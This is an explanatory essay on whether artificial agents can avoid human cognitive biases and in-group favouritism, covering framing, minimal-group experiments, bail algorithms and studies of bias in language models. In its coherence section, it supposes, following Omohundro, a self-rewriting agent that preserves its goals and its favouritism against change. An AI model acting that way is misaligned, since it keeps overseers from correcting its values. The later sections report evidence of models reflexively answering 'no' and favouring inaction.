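# Can artificial agents be built without human cognitive biases and in-group favouritism?

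## The human failures in question and how artificial agents are made

Human judgement goes wrong in predictable ways. People misjudge risks, treat members of their own group better than outsiders, and often give the future less weight than they think, on reflection, it deserves. An artificial agent is a program that chooses actions towards a goal. The term covers both a thermostat's control rule and a language model (a neural network that has learned to predict text) that can search the web and run code. Such programs now make decisions that people used to make, so psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers have asked whether the programs must share their makers' failures.

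### Cognitive bias

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from a stated standard, such as logic, probability theory or the known facts. In a well-known demonstration, reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 students read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under programme C, 400 people would die, while under programme D there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all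 600 would.

Programme A is the same as C, and B is the same as D, but 72 percent of the first group chose A and only 22 percent of the second group chose C.

Either choice is reasonable on its own. Both programmes save 200 people on average (a third of 600 is 200), so a cautious person may prefer the certainty and a bolder one the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman see the error in the way preferences reverse when the wording changes. They compare this to judging which of two mountains is taller, which should not depend on where the viewer stands. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But if the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the respondents (72% minus 22%) would have chosen differently if given the other wording. Tversky and Kahneman report the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

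Random scatter, which psychologists call noise, is a different kind of error. A bathroom scale that shows two kilograms too many every morning is biased. One that is two kilograms over on Monday and two under on Tuesday is noisy. Statisticians separate the two with an identity:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the average error, and variance measures how far individual errors spread around that average. Averaging many readings reduces the variance but not the bias. If the responses to the disease problem had varied only through noise, the two groups would have had roughly the same percentages. Chance differences between groups of this size are typically about six percentage points, but Tversky and Kahneman observed a difference of 50.

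The distinction matters for machines because language models usually pick their words partly at random. The same question can therefore get different answers, so testing for bias requires asking it many times. Turning off the randomness makes the answers repeatable but does not make them right.

### Every charge of bias needs a standard

Calling a choice biased implies that it departs from some rule or correct answer, known as the normative standard. This standard is easy to overlook because the classic experiments use ones that most readers accept at once. In the disease problem, the standard is what Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, call invariance, which means that different descriptions of the same options should not change the preference between them. The wider theory of rational choice also sets a standard. Tversky and Kahneman point out in *Rational Choice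 and the Framing of Decisions* that its founders conceived it as a model of an idealised decision maker, not as a description of real people.

Even here the charge can fail if the standard does not fit the case. The psychologist David Mandel objected that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". On that reading A and C are different programmes, because A might save more than 200 and more than 400 might die under C, so switching between them would be sensible. Mandel predicted that adding the word "exactly" would remove the effect. Joe and Leif (2013) tested this in a replication, reported in *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, and concluded that the framing effect is robust to precise wording. So the original charge probably stands. Mandel's objection still had the right form, because he accepted the percentages and disputed only whether the two questions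 were equivalent.

Some standards are much harder to dispute. In another problem from the 1981 paper, 150 respondents made two choices side by side. Most took a sure gain of $240 over a 25 percent chance of $1,000, and most took a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Altogether 73 percent picked this pair, and 3 percent picked the opposite pair. Adding the pieces up gives:

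| Pair of choices | With 25 percent probability | With 75 percent probability |
|---|---|---|
| The popular pair | win $240 | lose $760 |
| The unpopular pair | win $250 | lose $750 |

The unpopular pair is better by $10 whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined options to another 86 people, all of them chose the better one. People here break a rule that they always follow when they can see that it applies, which is about as strong as evidence of bias gets.

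### In-group favouritism

In-group favouritism means treating members of one's own group better than others only because they belong to it. Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, wanted to know how little it takes to produce this favouritism. In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) created a situation without self-interest or earlier hostility.

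*Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes experiments in which boys aged 14 and 15 guessed how many dots appeared on a screen or said which paintings they preferred, some by Paul Klee and some by Wassily Kandinsky. The experimenters then told each boy privately which group he belonged to, supposedly based on his answers but actually chosen at random. Nobody knew who else was in his group. Each boy then divided money between two others, whom he knew only by a code number and a group label, and never gave any to himself. Experiments of this design, with arbitrary labels and a division of points or trust, are now called minimal-group tests.

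The boys made their choices on a matrix, a row of boxes with a pair of numbers in each. There were 13 boxes, according to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*. In one version the own-group boy's points rise by one from box to box while the other boy's rise by two, with an equal split in the middle. Four of the boxes show what was at stake:

| Points to own-group boy | Points to other-group boy | Own group's lead | Total paid out |
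|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| 13 | 13 | 0 | 26 |
| 19 | 25 | −6 | 44 |

A boy who wants the most points for his own group, or the most money from the experimenters, should choose the bottom row. A fair-minded boy would choose 13 each. Only a boy who wants his group to be ahead of the other has a reason to choose the top row, because it gives his group a lead but fewer points. The textbook publisher Lumen Learning gives a typical choice as 8 points for the boy's own group and 3 for the other, although the same matrix offered 13 each. When both recipients belonged to the same group, the boys split the points more or less evenly.

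Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, report that the favouritism remained when Billig and Tajfel (1973) told participants openly that groups were assigned at random, so it did not depend on the boys believing they shared a taste in painting. Gerard and Hoyt raise a more awkward objection, that the boys could tell from talk of "groups" what the experimenters expected of them. Tajfel and Turner reply that participants' reports after the sessions showed no shared idea of the proper way to behave, and that the few who guessed the hypothesis did not always conform to it. They add that the objection, even if true, does not explain why a bare hint sets off competition between groups so much more easily than fairness. That is a good answer, but it leaves open that a learned expectation about how groups behave could be part of the mechanism. This matters for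 minimal-group tests on language models, which can pick up such expectations from text.

In-group favouritism is widespread but easy to overstate, because most people are fair most of the time and group labels influence the remaining choices. *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* reports favouritism in every country it covers, though its size varied greatly. Overall, facing a member of one's own group multiplied the odds of a generous choice by 4.57, which would raise a 50 percent chance of generosity to about 82 percent. Generally generous people discriminated more than selfish ones, so favouritism is not just a form of selfishness. However, Tajfel and Turner themselves call fairness an influential strategy in these experiments. *Utilitarianism in minimal-group decision making is less common than equality-based morality* gave participants a choice between an equal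 split, a split with a larger total and a competitive split. In its two samples, the equal split accounted for 75 and 71 percent of choices, and the competitive split for 9 and 8 percent.

Tajfel and Turner attribute in-group favouritism to self-esteem, arguing that people draw part of their self-image from their groups and so want those groups to compare well. A program may have no self-image to protect, which would remove one cause of favouritism. But the definition concerns treatment, not motive, so a program that gives 8 points to one label and 3 to another solely because of the labels still meets it.

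The charge of favouritism rests on a standard of impartiality, which means giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever holds them. In laboratory experiments, the group labels are meaningless by design, and hardly anyone would defend them as a reason to favour someone. Outside the laboratory, people disagree about what counts as a good reason. A nurse who attends first to the patients on her own ward favours a group, but her job gives her grounds for it.

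### Short-termism

Short-termism is giving later outcomes less weight than the agent's own aims, or some other stated standard, would justify. Nearly everyone gives later outcomes somewhat less weight, and the rate at which the weight falls with delay is called the discount rate. There are often good grounds for discounting, because the promised outcome may never arrive or because money received today can earn interest. Whether it counts as short-termism depends on the standard used. A person who wants a comfortable old age but keeps putting off saving for it falls short by her own standard. If someone cares nothing for people born two centuries from now, however, he may be consistent, and a critic who calls him short-sighted has to appeal to a moral standard he may not share.

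### Writing an agent and training one

The older way to make an agent is to write down its goal and its decision rule. A classic chess program scores positions with a formula and searches for the moves that lead to the best score. An agent for the disease problem would need only a few lines of code. It would convert each programme's possible outcomes into numbers of survivors, give each number a value, weight the values by their probabilities and pick the programme with the largest sum.

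Suppose the designer values each outcome at the square root of the number of survivors, so that each additional life adds slightly less value. The certain programme scores √200, about 14.1, and the gamble scores a third of √600, about 8.2. The agent chooses the certain programme under either wording, because it converts "400 will die" to "200 survive" before calculating the value.

A small change brings the human pattern back. Suppose the agent treats outcomes as gains or losses, depending on how the question describes them, and scores a gain as its square root and a loss as minus its square root. In the saving version nothing changes, and the sure gain wins by 14.1 to 8.2. In the dying version the sure loss scores −√400, or −20, and the gamble scores two-thirds of −√600, about −16.3, so the agent now gambles. This is a simplified form of prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman used to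 explain their own results. How free a written rule is of framing effects therefore depends on its designer, who can check for them by reading the rule.

In training, by contrast, the designer sets up a neural network, which is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers (billions of them in a large language model), and a procedure that adjusts those numbers until the outputs score well. Nobody writes the resulting decision rule or can simply read it from the trained network.

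Language models are first pretrained on a very large body of mostly human text. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. Training then adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the one that actually followed. Formally, it lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the true next word or fragment. This rewards accurate prediction of what people write, which includes their mistakes as well as their knowledge.

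A pretrained network continues text but does not yet reliably answer questions. Developers add preference tuning, which rewards answers that human raters or other models prefer. In a common version, the model produces two answers to the same request and a rater marks the better one. Another network learns to predict the raters' choices, and developers adjust the model towards answers that this network predicts raters would prefer. Many developers also reward results that a computer can check, such as a correct sum or a program that passes its tests.

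To turn the model into an agent, developers wrap an ordinary program around it. When the model writes a search query or a command, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text in front of the model, which continues from there. For memory, the program stores notes and puts them back into the text later. An agent's decisions therefore depend on the search results and saved notes as well as on the model, and slanted notes can bias an agent even if its underlying model is sound.

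In their survey of published work, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) trace cognitive biases in language models to three parts of this process. Pretraining text contains patterns of human error. Preference tuning can amplify these errors because the raters are biased too. The third source is the network's usual design, in which each position in a text can draw only on the positions before it. This inclines the model to treat information differently depending on its order, whatever the text is about.

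### Three questions, five positions

That last source has nothing to do with human psychology, so the question "are machines biased like us?" is too coarse. Three questions need separate answers: whether an agent must have the human failures, whether the agents now in use have them, and whether artificial agents would have failures of their own. People often mistake evidence on one for evidence on another. The few lines of code above show that an agent without the framing effect is possible, but they are not evidence about any chatbot. If a chatbot falls for the disease problem, its successor may still avoid it. And an agent could be free of every bias in the psychology textbooks but still favour whichever option it reads first.

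There are five positions on these questions. The first is that designers can build machines free of these failures, because the failures come from human brains and human history rather than from decision-making itself. The second, held by many language model researchers, is that agents trained on human data inherit human failures. The third is that any agent with limited time, memory and data has to take shortcuts, which lead to systematic errors. The fourth concerns only favouritism, and holds that it arises from the way agents interact, whatever their training. The fifth and most sceptical is that there is no neutral target, so removing a bias always means choosing somebody's standard over somebody else's.

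## The case that machines can be built without them

People who think unbiased machines are possible argue that a machine can make decisions without human failings, and that some machines already do better than people at certain jobs. They do not usually claim that today's machines are free of these failings. Part of their case is theoretical and concerns where biases come from and how much a designer controls. The rest is evidence from comparisons since the 1950s, in which simple formulas mostly outperformed experts.

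### A different origin

Many human biases are usually explained as side effects of a brain that evolved to decide quickly and with little effort. Some of the causes are bodily. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, cite research that links noradrenaline, a chemical messenger in the brain, to implicit racial bias, and low blood sugar to aggression between spouses. A program has neither noradrenaline nor blood sugar, so at least these causes don't apply to it.

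Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early design for a benevolent artificial mind, argued that an AI's psychology would probably differ from ours in ways that depend partly on its designers' decisions. The legal paper *Behavioral Biases and Judicial Decision-Making in Brazil* treats biases as intrinsic to human beings and therefore proposes algorithmic decisions as one possible remedy for biased judging, provided that the algorithms are transparent and periodically audited.

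The argument from origins rules out biological causes of bias in machines, but the same behaviour can have other causes. Order effects in language models, for example, come from the design of the network. A model can also learn human biases from text that people wrote. So the argument shows that a machine need not share our failures, but it doesn't show that any particular machine lacks them.

### A rule that never reads the label

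A designer who writes the decision rule can go further and leave group membership out of it. Suppose a town council uses a program to divide 40 hours of home care between two residents in proportion to need, which a nurse scores:

hours = 40 × own need ÷ total need

Ana has a need of 3 and Ben a need of 1, so Ana gets 30 hours and Ben gets 10. Ana belongs to the Blues and Ben to the Greens, but the program never receives that information, so the hours would stay the same if they swapped groups. Each unit of need counts equally, whoever has it, as impartiality requires.

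A program's output logically cannot depend on an input that the program does not have, and anyone can check this by reading one line of code. No human official can offer the same guarantee. Giubilini and Savulescu point out that racist intuitions often distort the judgement even of people with egalitarian principles.

The trouble starts when the rule uses a detail that goes along with the label. Suppose the town has 100 Blues and 100 Greens, all with the same need. Of the Blues, 80 live north of the river, but only 20 of the Greens do. The council now gives every northern resident 10 extra hours, because the carers' depot is there and visits cost less. Blues receive an average of 8 extra hours and Greens an average of 2:

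gap = 10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 6 hours

The council chose that bonus and can abolish it, but a program that learns from past decisions can arrive at a similar bonus that nobody chose. Suppose the old officials gave every Blue 10 hours more than a Green with the same need, and the council trains a program to imitate them, giving it each person's need and district but not their group. Since 80 of the 100 northerners are Blues, northerners received 8 extra hours on average. Southerners, of whom 20 in 100 are Blues, received 2. The program therefore learns to give northerners 6 hours more than southerners with the same need, which puts Blues ahead of Greens by an average of 6 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 3.6 hours.

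Leaving out the group label removed 64 percent of the old favouritism. If the program is also given surnames and schools, some of it may return, because together these details identify the group more reliably.

Strictly speaking, the program does not show in-group favouritism. A Green in the north gets as many hours as a Blue next door, and changing a resident's group label would not change their hours. But Greens as a group still get fewer hours because of what the officials did. Whether that is unfair depends on which of several conflicting fairness criteria one accepts. The council can at least measure the gap if it records group membership but keeps the rule from using it.

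### Coherence and the traveller who pays to go in circles

To write a safe rule, the designer must think of every way a bias might enter. Another argument is that sufficiently capable agents will find and repair their own flaws, which would spare the designer much of this work. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a conference talk transcript, the AI researcher Omohundro (2009) illustrates this argument with an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis.

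Suppose this agent is in Chicago with $100 and will pay $1 to move to any city it prefers to its present one. It pays to go to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago, which leaves it with $97. After 33 of these round trips it has $1 left and is still in Chicago, although it preferred each city to the one it had just left. Omohundro notes that such an agent would waste time and energy driving in circles even without a trader to take its money.

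An agent that gives each city a number and always prefers the higher number cannot fall into this trap. If Memphis scores above New York and New York above Chicago, then Chicago cannot score above Memphis. Economists call this kind of scoring a utility function. The expected utility theorem extends the idea to gambles. In Omohundro's version, others can exploit an agent unless it acts as if it were maximising its average utility, using probabilities that it updates correctly on new evidence. An exploited agent loses resources and gains nothing it values in return. The people who chose the pair of gambles that was $10 worse whatever happened made this kind of error.

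Such errors are also a disadvantage in markets and natural selection, but only while a competitor is exploiting them, which would explain why people still have so many. Omohundro argues that an AI able to examine and rewrite itself would consider every possible vulnerability and have a reason to remove all its irrationalities, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he argued that self-improvement makes systems converge on a single architecture derived from von Neumann's work on the foundations of economics.

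The condition about expense matters because checking every possible set of choices for consistency could use more of an agent's resources than the occasional bad trade would. A later paper by Omohundro discusses the effects of limited computing power. An agent can also protect itself in simpler ways. If it remembers paying to leave Chicago, it can refuse to pay to return, which protects its money but leaves its preferences circular. There is therefore a real pressure towards coherence, but it may stop well short of perfect rationality.

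A deeper objection is that coherence does not determine what an agent values. Suppose an agent chooses among the same boxes as Tajfel's schoolboys, and its utility is its own group's lead over the other group. It will always choose 7 points for its own group and 1 for the other. Its preferences are never circular, so no sequence of trades can drain its resources. It is as coherent as an agent that maximises the two groups' total, which would choose 19 for its own group and 25 for the other. Coherence also does not determine how much an agent cares about the future. An agent that halves the weight of an outcome with each day of delay can be consistent and hardly care about next month.

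Self-improvement would not remove the tribal agent's favouritism either. In Omohundro's account, agents protect their utility functions because a future self with different goals would work against their present ones. A tribal agent that learned to rewrite its own code would therefore have a reason to preserve its favouritism and become better at acting on it. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the paper behind the talk, warns that even systems with harmless goals can behave harmfully unless people design them carefully. The coherence argument therefore covers, at most, inconsistent choices, which are only one of the failures in question.

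### The ideal observer and the artificial moral advisor

If rationality does not supply the right values, someone else must supply them. One candidate is the "ideal observer" that the philosopher Roderick Firth described in 1952. On his theory, to call an act right is to claim that this observer would react to it in a certain way, for example with approval. Critics objected that no human being fits the description. Giubilini and Savulescu accept this and propose software that would come closer, which they call the artificial moral advisor.

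A user who cares about animal welfare would tell the advisor so. The advisor would then find out how nearby restaurants source their meat and recommend the one that best meets the user's standard. Giubilini and Savulescu compare it with Firth's observer feature by feature:

| Firth's ideal observer | The artificial moral advisor |
|---|---|
| Knows all non-ethical facts | Gathers the facts that matter by the user's criteria |
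| Can picture and use all of them at once | Processes more of them than a person could |
| Is disinterested | Favours nobody, unless the user instructs it to |
| Is dispassionate | Has no emotions, though it may advise on which ones are appropriate |
| Is consistent | Gives the same advice for the same criteria and facts |
| Is otherwise a normal human being | Is not a person, but works together with one |

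The biggest difference is that Firth's observer gives the same verdict for everyone, while the advisor's recommendations depend on the user's principles. Giubilini and Savulescu want this in order to respect people's autonomy. They also think that surprising advice can lead users to revise their principles. A utilitarian (someone who wants to maximise everyone's total welfare) might learn that his theory requires him to give away most of his income, and then either give more or adopt a milder version of the theory.

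Giubilini and Savulescu acknowledge that this advisor would serve a psychopath as efficiently as a saint. They therefore propose that its programmers consult a pool of moral experts and build in basic filters, so that it would not, for example, recommend killing or stealing. Such filters might keep the advisor from helping a murderer, but probably not a landlord who wants tenants of his own religion, unless the experts had anticipated such a case. Stricter filters would prevent that, but would leave more of the moral decisions to whoever chose the experts.

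Many psychologists think that emotions are essential to moral judgement. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that emotions serve partly as shortcuts for calculations people have no time to do, and partly to draw attention to what matters in a situation. They think software could eventually do both with less prejudice. They concede that it cannot supply the feeling of approval that people may need to endorse its advice, and that people need emotions to act on their judgements.

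The advisor was only a proposal when they published it, so it is evidence of what designers might aim for, not of what they can achieve. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, consider the allocation of kidneys for transplant. They propose combining a method that starts from moral principles with one that learns from people's judgements, to help avoid ignorance, confusion and bias. Allocating kidneys is a much narrower task than advising someone on their whole moral life, so it is easier to state what the system should do.

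### Formulas against experts

The optimists' best evidence comes from narrow tasks. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of making predictions about people, such as how a patient will respond to treatment. Grove and Meehl later described both methods in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In the clinical method, an expert considers the available information, sometimes with colleagues, and makes a judgement. In the mechanical method, an equation or other fixed procedure combines the information. The comparison is about who or what combines the data, which can include an interviewer's impressions in either case.

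Across 136 studies on a wide range of subjects, Grove and Meehl found the mechanical method "almost invariably equal to or superior" to the clinical method, in which an expert judges informally. The studies come from a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier research) that Grove and four colleagues published in 2000. According to *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the clinical method was more accurate in no more than 5 percent of them.

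The formulas' advantage is often modest. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners spanning 56 years, and found only "somewhat greater accuracy" for the statistical methods. Still, an advantage that appears in so many fields is hard to attribute to chance.

This advantage is less clear evidence about bias, because accuracy depends on variance as well as bias, and a formula reduces variance by giving the same answer to the same case every time. Suppose an expert's forecasts of exam marks are 1 point too high on average, with errors that have a variance of 9, while a formula's forecasts are always exactly 2 points too high. The expert's average squared error is 1 + 9 = 10, and the formula's is 4 + 0 = 4, so the formula is more accurate even though its bias is twice as large. Research in Meehl's tradition is therefore strong evidence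 that machines can make smaller errors than experts, but weaker evidence that they can be free of systematic errors.

### Judges and an algorithm in New York

Bail decisions are a harder test because they affect people's liberty and judges might discriminate. New York City judges decide whether to release defendants before trial by predicting whether the defendants would fail to appear in court. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) call this prediction intrinsically difficult even for experienced judges, because people handle probabilities badly.

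*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared such judges with an algorithm, using a large set of cases the city's courts heard between 2008 and 2013. The algorithm combined many small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about the defendant and the case. It used only information the judge also had at the hearing.

Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. The judge notices that 60 of them have family in the courtroom and releases those 60, of whom 6 later miss their court date. An algorithm trained only on the files and outcomes will estimate the risk at 10 percent for all 100. But if the other 40 have a true risk of 30 percent, releasing them would lead to 12 missed dates, not the 4 the algorithm predicts. Because the data leave out what the judge noticed,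 the algorithm would wrongly appear to have identified 40 people who were safe to release.

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this partly by comparing lenient judges with strict ones, who see similar defendants because cases reach judges more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge jails 10 out of 100 defendants and a strict judge jails 20 out of another 100. A researcher can have the algorithm pick, from the 90 people the lenient judge released, the 10 it rates riskiest and would jail. The algorithm and the strict judge then each leave 80 people free, and the researcher knows how all of them behaved. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 get into trouble, the algorithm has chosen better at the same jailing rate.

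In one policy simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities. The reduction in disparities matters most here because it suggests that accuracy and equal treatment do not always conflict.

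Both figures come from simulations, and both are maximums. The comparison of strict and lenient judges shows what happens when an algorithm jails additional people. Researchers must estimate the outcomes for people whom the judges jailed but the algorithm would release. But later work supports the view that judges make real errors. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports an estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics.

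Other algorithms have done worse. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have consulted for more than a million defendants, uses over 130 undisclosed variables to predict who will reoffend. According to *Psychological AI*, it is no more accurate than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. Dressel and Farid had similarly found that laypeople could predict reoffending as accurately as statistical algorithms.

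Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated that experiment and got almost the same result. The algorithms outperformed people on all three of the other datasets they tried. The gap was especially large when participants received no immediate feedback on their predictions. Judges at bail hearings do not get immediate feedback either, so the conditions in which people matched the algorithms seem less realistic.

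### From a good prediction to a good decision

The optimists' case is strongest for a narrow task with a measurable outcome and an agreed goal. Bail is a narrow task, but its outcomes are only partly measurable, and people do not agree on the goal. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that judges may care about things other than the outcome the algorithm predicts, such as violent crime in particular or racial inequity. A judge who jails fewer people from one neighbourhood than the algorithm recommends may be predicting badly or pursuing a different aim.

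In practice, a person also usually stands between the algorithm and the decision. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read invented cases, some with an estimate of the defendant's risk of reoffending and some without:

| Defendant | Chance of prison without the estimate | Chance of prison with it |
|---|---|---|
| Affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% |
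| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% |

Without the risk estimate, the judges were harder on affluent defendants by 13.7 percentage points, but with it they were harder on poor defendants by 16.8 points. Even if the estimates were sound, the judges used them differently for rich and poor defendants.

Real judges also respond to an algorithm's recommendations, apart from its predictions. Albright (2024) compared bail decisions made with and without an algorithmic recommendation. In borderline cases, recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 50 percent. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protects judges from blame if a released defendant later commits a violent crime. That is useful if judges had been jailing people to protect their own reputations, but it also means that a mistaken recommendation can affect decisions across a whole court.

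Some people think courts should not use predictions of risk to decide who is held before trial. A New York reform allowed people awaiting trial for nonviolent offences to go free without bail, whatever their predicted risk. Dressel told Yale Scientific, a student magazine, that she approved, because she thinks nobody should lose their liberty on the basis of risk before a fair trial. Her objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate and impartial algorithm.

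## The case that agents trained on human data take the failures over

The bail algorithm in New York learned from what defendants did after their release. A language model learns mostly from what people wrote, and then from which answers people liked, so many researchers expect it to inherit human failings.

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) go further in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*. They claim that models have absorbed human biases and often show them in exaggerated form, and that many of these biases get worse with each new generation of models. They also describe a feedback loop in which people adopt a model's biases, and their decisions then enter the text and feedback from which later models learn. In hiring experiments they cite, people copied a moderately biased system's racial preferences almost exactly and resisted only when the bias was extreme.

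Their paper is a short commentary on other experiments, including some of their own, so each claim is only as strong as the experiments behind it. The paper discloses that Lehr owns shares in a company that works on debiasing machine-learning models.

### How human errors could get into a model

The simplest route is imitation. Suppose a question about two medical treatments appears many times in the training text, and 70 percent of writers give the answer that the framing suggests. If the network gives that answer a probability *p*, its average loss is

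−0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*)

which is lowest at *p* = 0.7. A perfectly trained network would therefore repeat the error exactly as often as people make it. A larger network would only predict the error more accurately. It might also learn that the error is rarer in statistics textbooks than in chat forums, in which case the wording of a prompt could bring out either answer.

A model can learn a prejudice from text that never states it. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, give the example of the word "philosopher". If that word appears more often near male names, a model asked to describe a philosopher will probably describe a man.

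Preference tuning can exaggerate a mild lean. Suppose a model asked for advice recommends acting half the time and leaving things alone the other half, and 60 percent of raters prefer the advice to leave things alone. In the usual mathematical treatment, the odds that raters prefer one answer to another are *e* raised to the difference in reward. Odds of 60 to 40 are 1.5, so the cautious answer earns about 0.41 more reward. Tuning then raises the model's reward, while a penalty of strength β keeps it close to its starting point. The best compromise multiplies the odds of the cautious answer by

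*e*^(0.41/β) = 1.5^(1/β)

With β at 0.1, this is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and the probability of the cautious answer rises from 50 percent to 98 percent. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, but the calculation shows how raters split 60 to 40 could produce a model that nearly always gives the same advice, without anyone intending it.

The order effects that come from the network's design do not depend on human error. Training may teach the network to compensate for them, but the architecture does not guarantee that it will. People also show order effects, so a model that shows one can look human without having inherited it from human data.

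### Copying biases from papers about bias

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, found signs that psychologists' many published descriptions of human errors make models more likely to commit those errors, even though the descriptions clearly label them as errors. They found this in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and Qwen 2.5, an open model from China.

They tested loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The models decided whether to accept coin tosses that would win $6 or lose some other amount. A model that accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses one of $5 has a loss-aversion score of

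λ = (6/5 + 6/4) ÷ 2 = 1.35

A score of 1 means that gains and losses count equally. GPT-4o scored 1.09 with nothing to read beforehand. When Yechiam and Tarabeih first gave it the abstract of a review reporting a human λ of 1.96, it scored 1.79. With the full text of that review, it scored 1.52. With an abstract reporting a human λ of 1.07, it scored 1.04. Qwen's scores moved in the same direction but much less, with 1.17 after the first abstract and 1.05 after the second.

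This may be partly because the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided. Yechiam and Tarabeih avoided that problem in another experiment. They described an invented study in which people had been either loss-averse or unusually keen to gamble, then asked the models for their own choices. GPT-4o copied the behaviour it read about, and the sample size made little difference. It scored about 1.26 after reading about 10,583 loss-averse people and 1.22 after reading about only 43, but 1.07 after reading about the keen gamblers.

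The models also copied behaviour that revealed no preference. Yechiam and Tarabeih invented two currencies, the Tenit and the Tana, which exchanged one to one. They told the models that people had chosen 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas, as anyone with no preference between the currencies would. The models still favoured Tenits, and GPT-4o's explanations always described people's choices as a preference for that currency.

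The simulated participants copied people less often, but did not stop, when copying lowered their expected winnings. In a version where people really did prefer one currency, 37.5 percent of the simulated participants copied them when it cost nothing, and 17 percent did when it halved the expected winnings.

In all these experiments, the description of human behaviour was in the prompt, so they are good evidence that the two models copied what they had just read. The same descriptions could plausibly have a similar effect when scattered through the training text, but these experiments did not test that.

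### Moral dilemmas and the lean towards "no"

In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested people and models on the same realistic moral problems. Researchers need such a comparison to claim that models amplify human bias.

Their first study compared a representative sample of 285 Americans with four models. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Each person and model considered 22 situations. Thirteen were moral dilemmas that set the best overall outcome against a moral rule, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water during a drought.

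People tend to judge harm they cause by acting as worse than equal harm they allow by doing nothing, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. The models had a stronger omission bias than the people did. The models favoured inaction whether or not the action would have broken a moral rule, so respect for moral rules does not explain the bias.

The models also seemed more altruistic than people in the problems about the common good, but figures in 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* suggest that much of this apparent altruism was inaction too. One problem concerned a person who hates a job that helps many others. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it required acting or carrying on as before. The models also chose it about half the time when it required acting, but 99.25 percent of the time when it only required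 carrying on.

The second study, with 474 people, also tested whether the wording of a question changed the answer. In one scenario, a person is on an important call when a roommate has a serious problem. One version asks whether to leave the call and help, and another asks whether to stay on the call and not help. Answering "no" to both is contradictory, because the first "no" means staying and the second means leaving. Cheung and colleagues found that most of the models leaned towards "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

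A third study, with 491 people, used everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. The average gap between the two wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the models. Both biases therefore appeared outside the original dilemmas. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, found that GPT-4o, unlike the other models, did not lean towards "no" in the tests it reported.

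*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found a lean towards "no". It tested whether models share people's tendency to agree with whatever a survey question states, but the models favoured "no" even where "no" meant agreement. In English, replacing neutral A and B answers with "yes" and "no" increased the number of negative answers by between 31 and 203 percent, depending on the model.

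Omission bias fits the inheritance theory well, because people have it and the models have it more strongly. It may not be an error, though, since many people believe on reflection that doing harm is worse than allowing it. The lean towards "no" is plainly an error, because it leads the models to give opposite advice on the same decision, which nobody can defend. But people hardly show this lean, so the models probably didn't learn it by imitating human answers.

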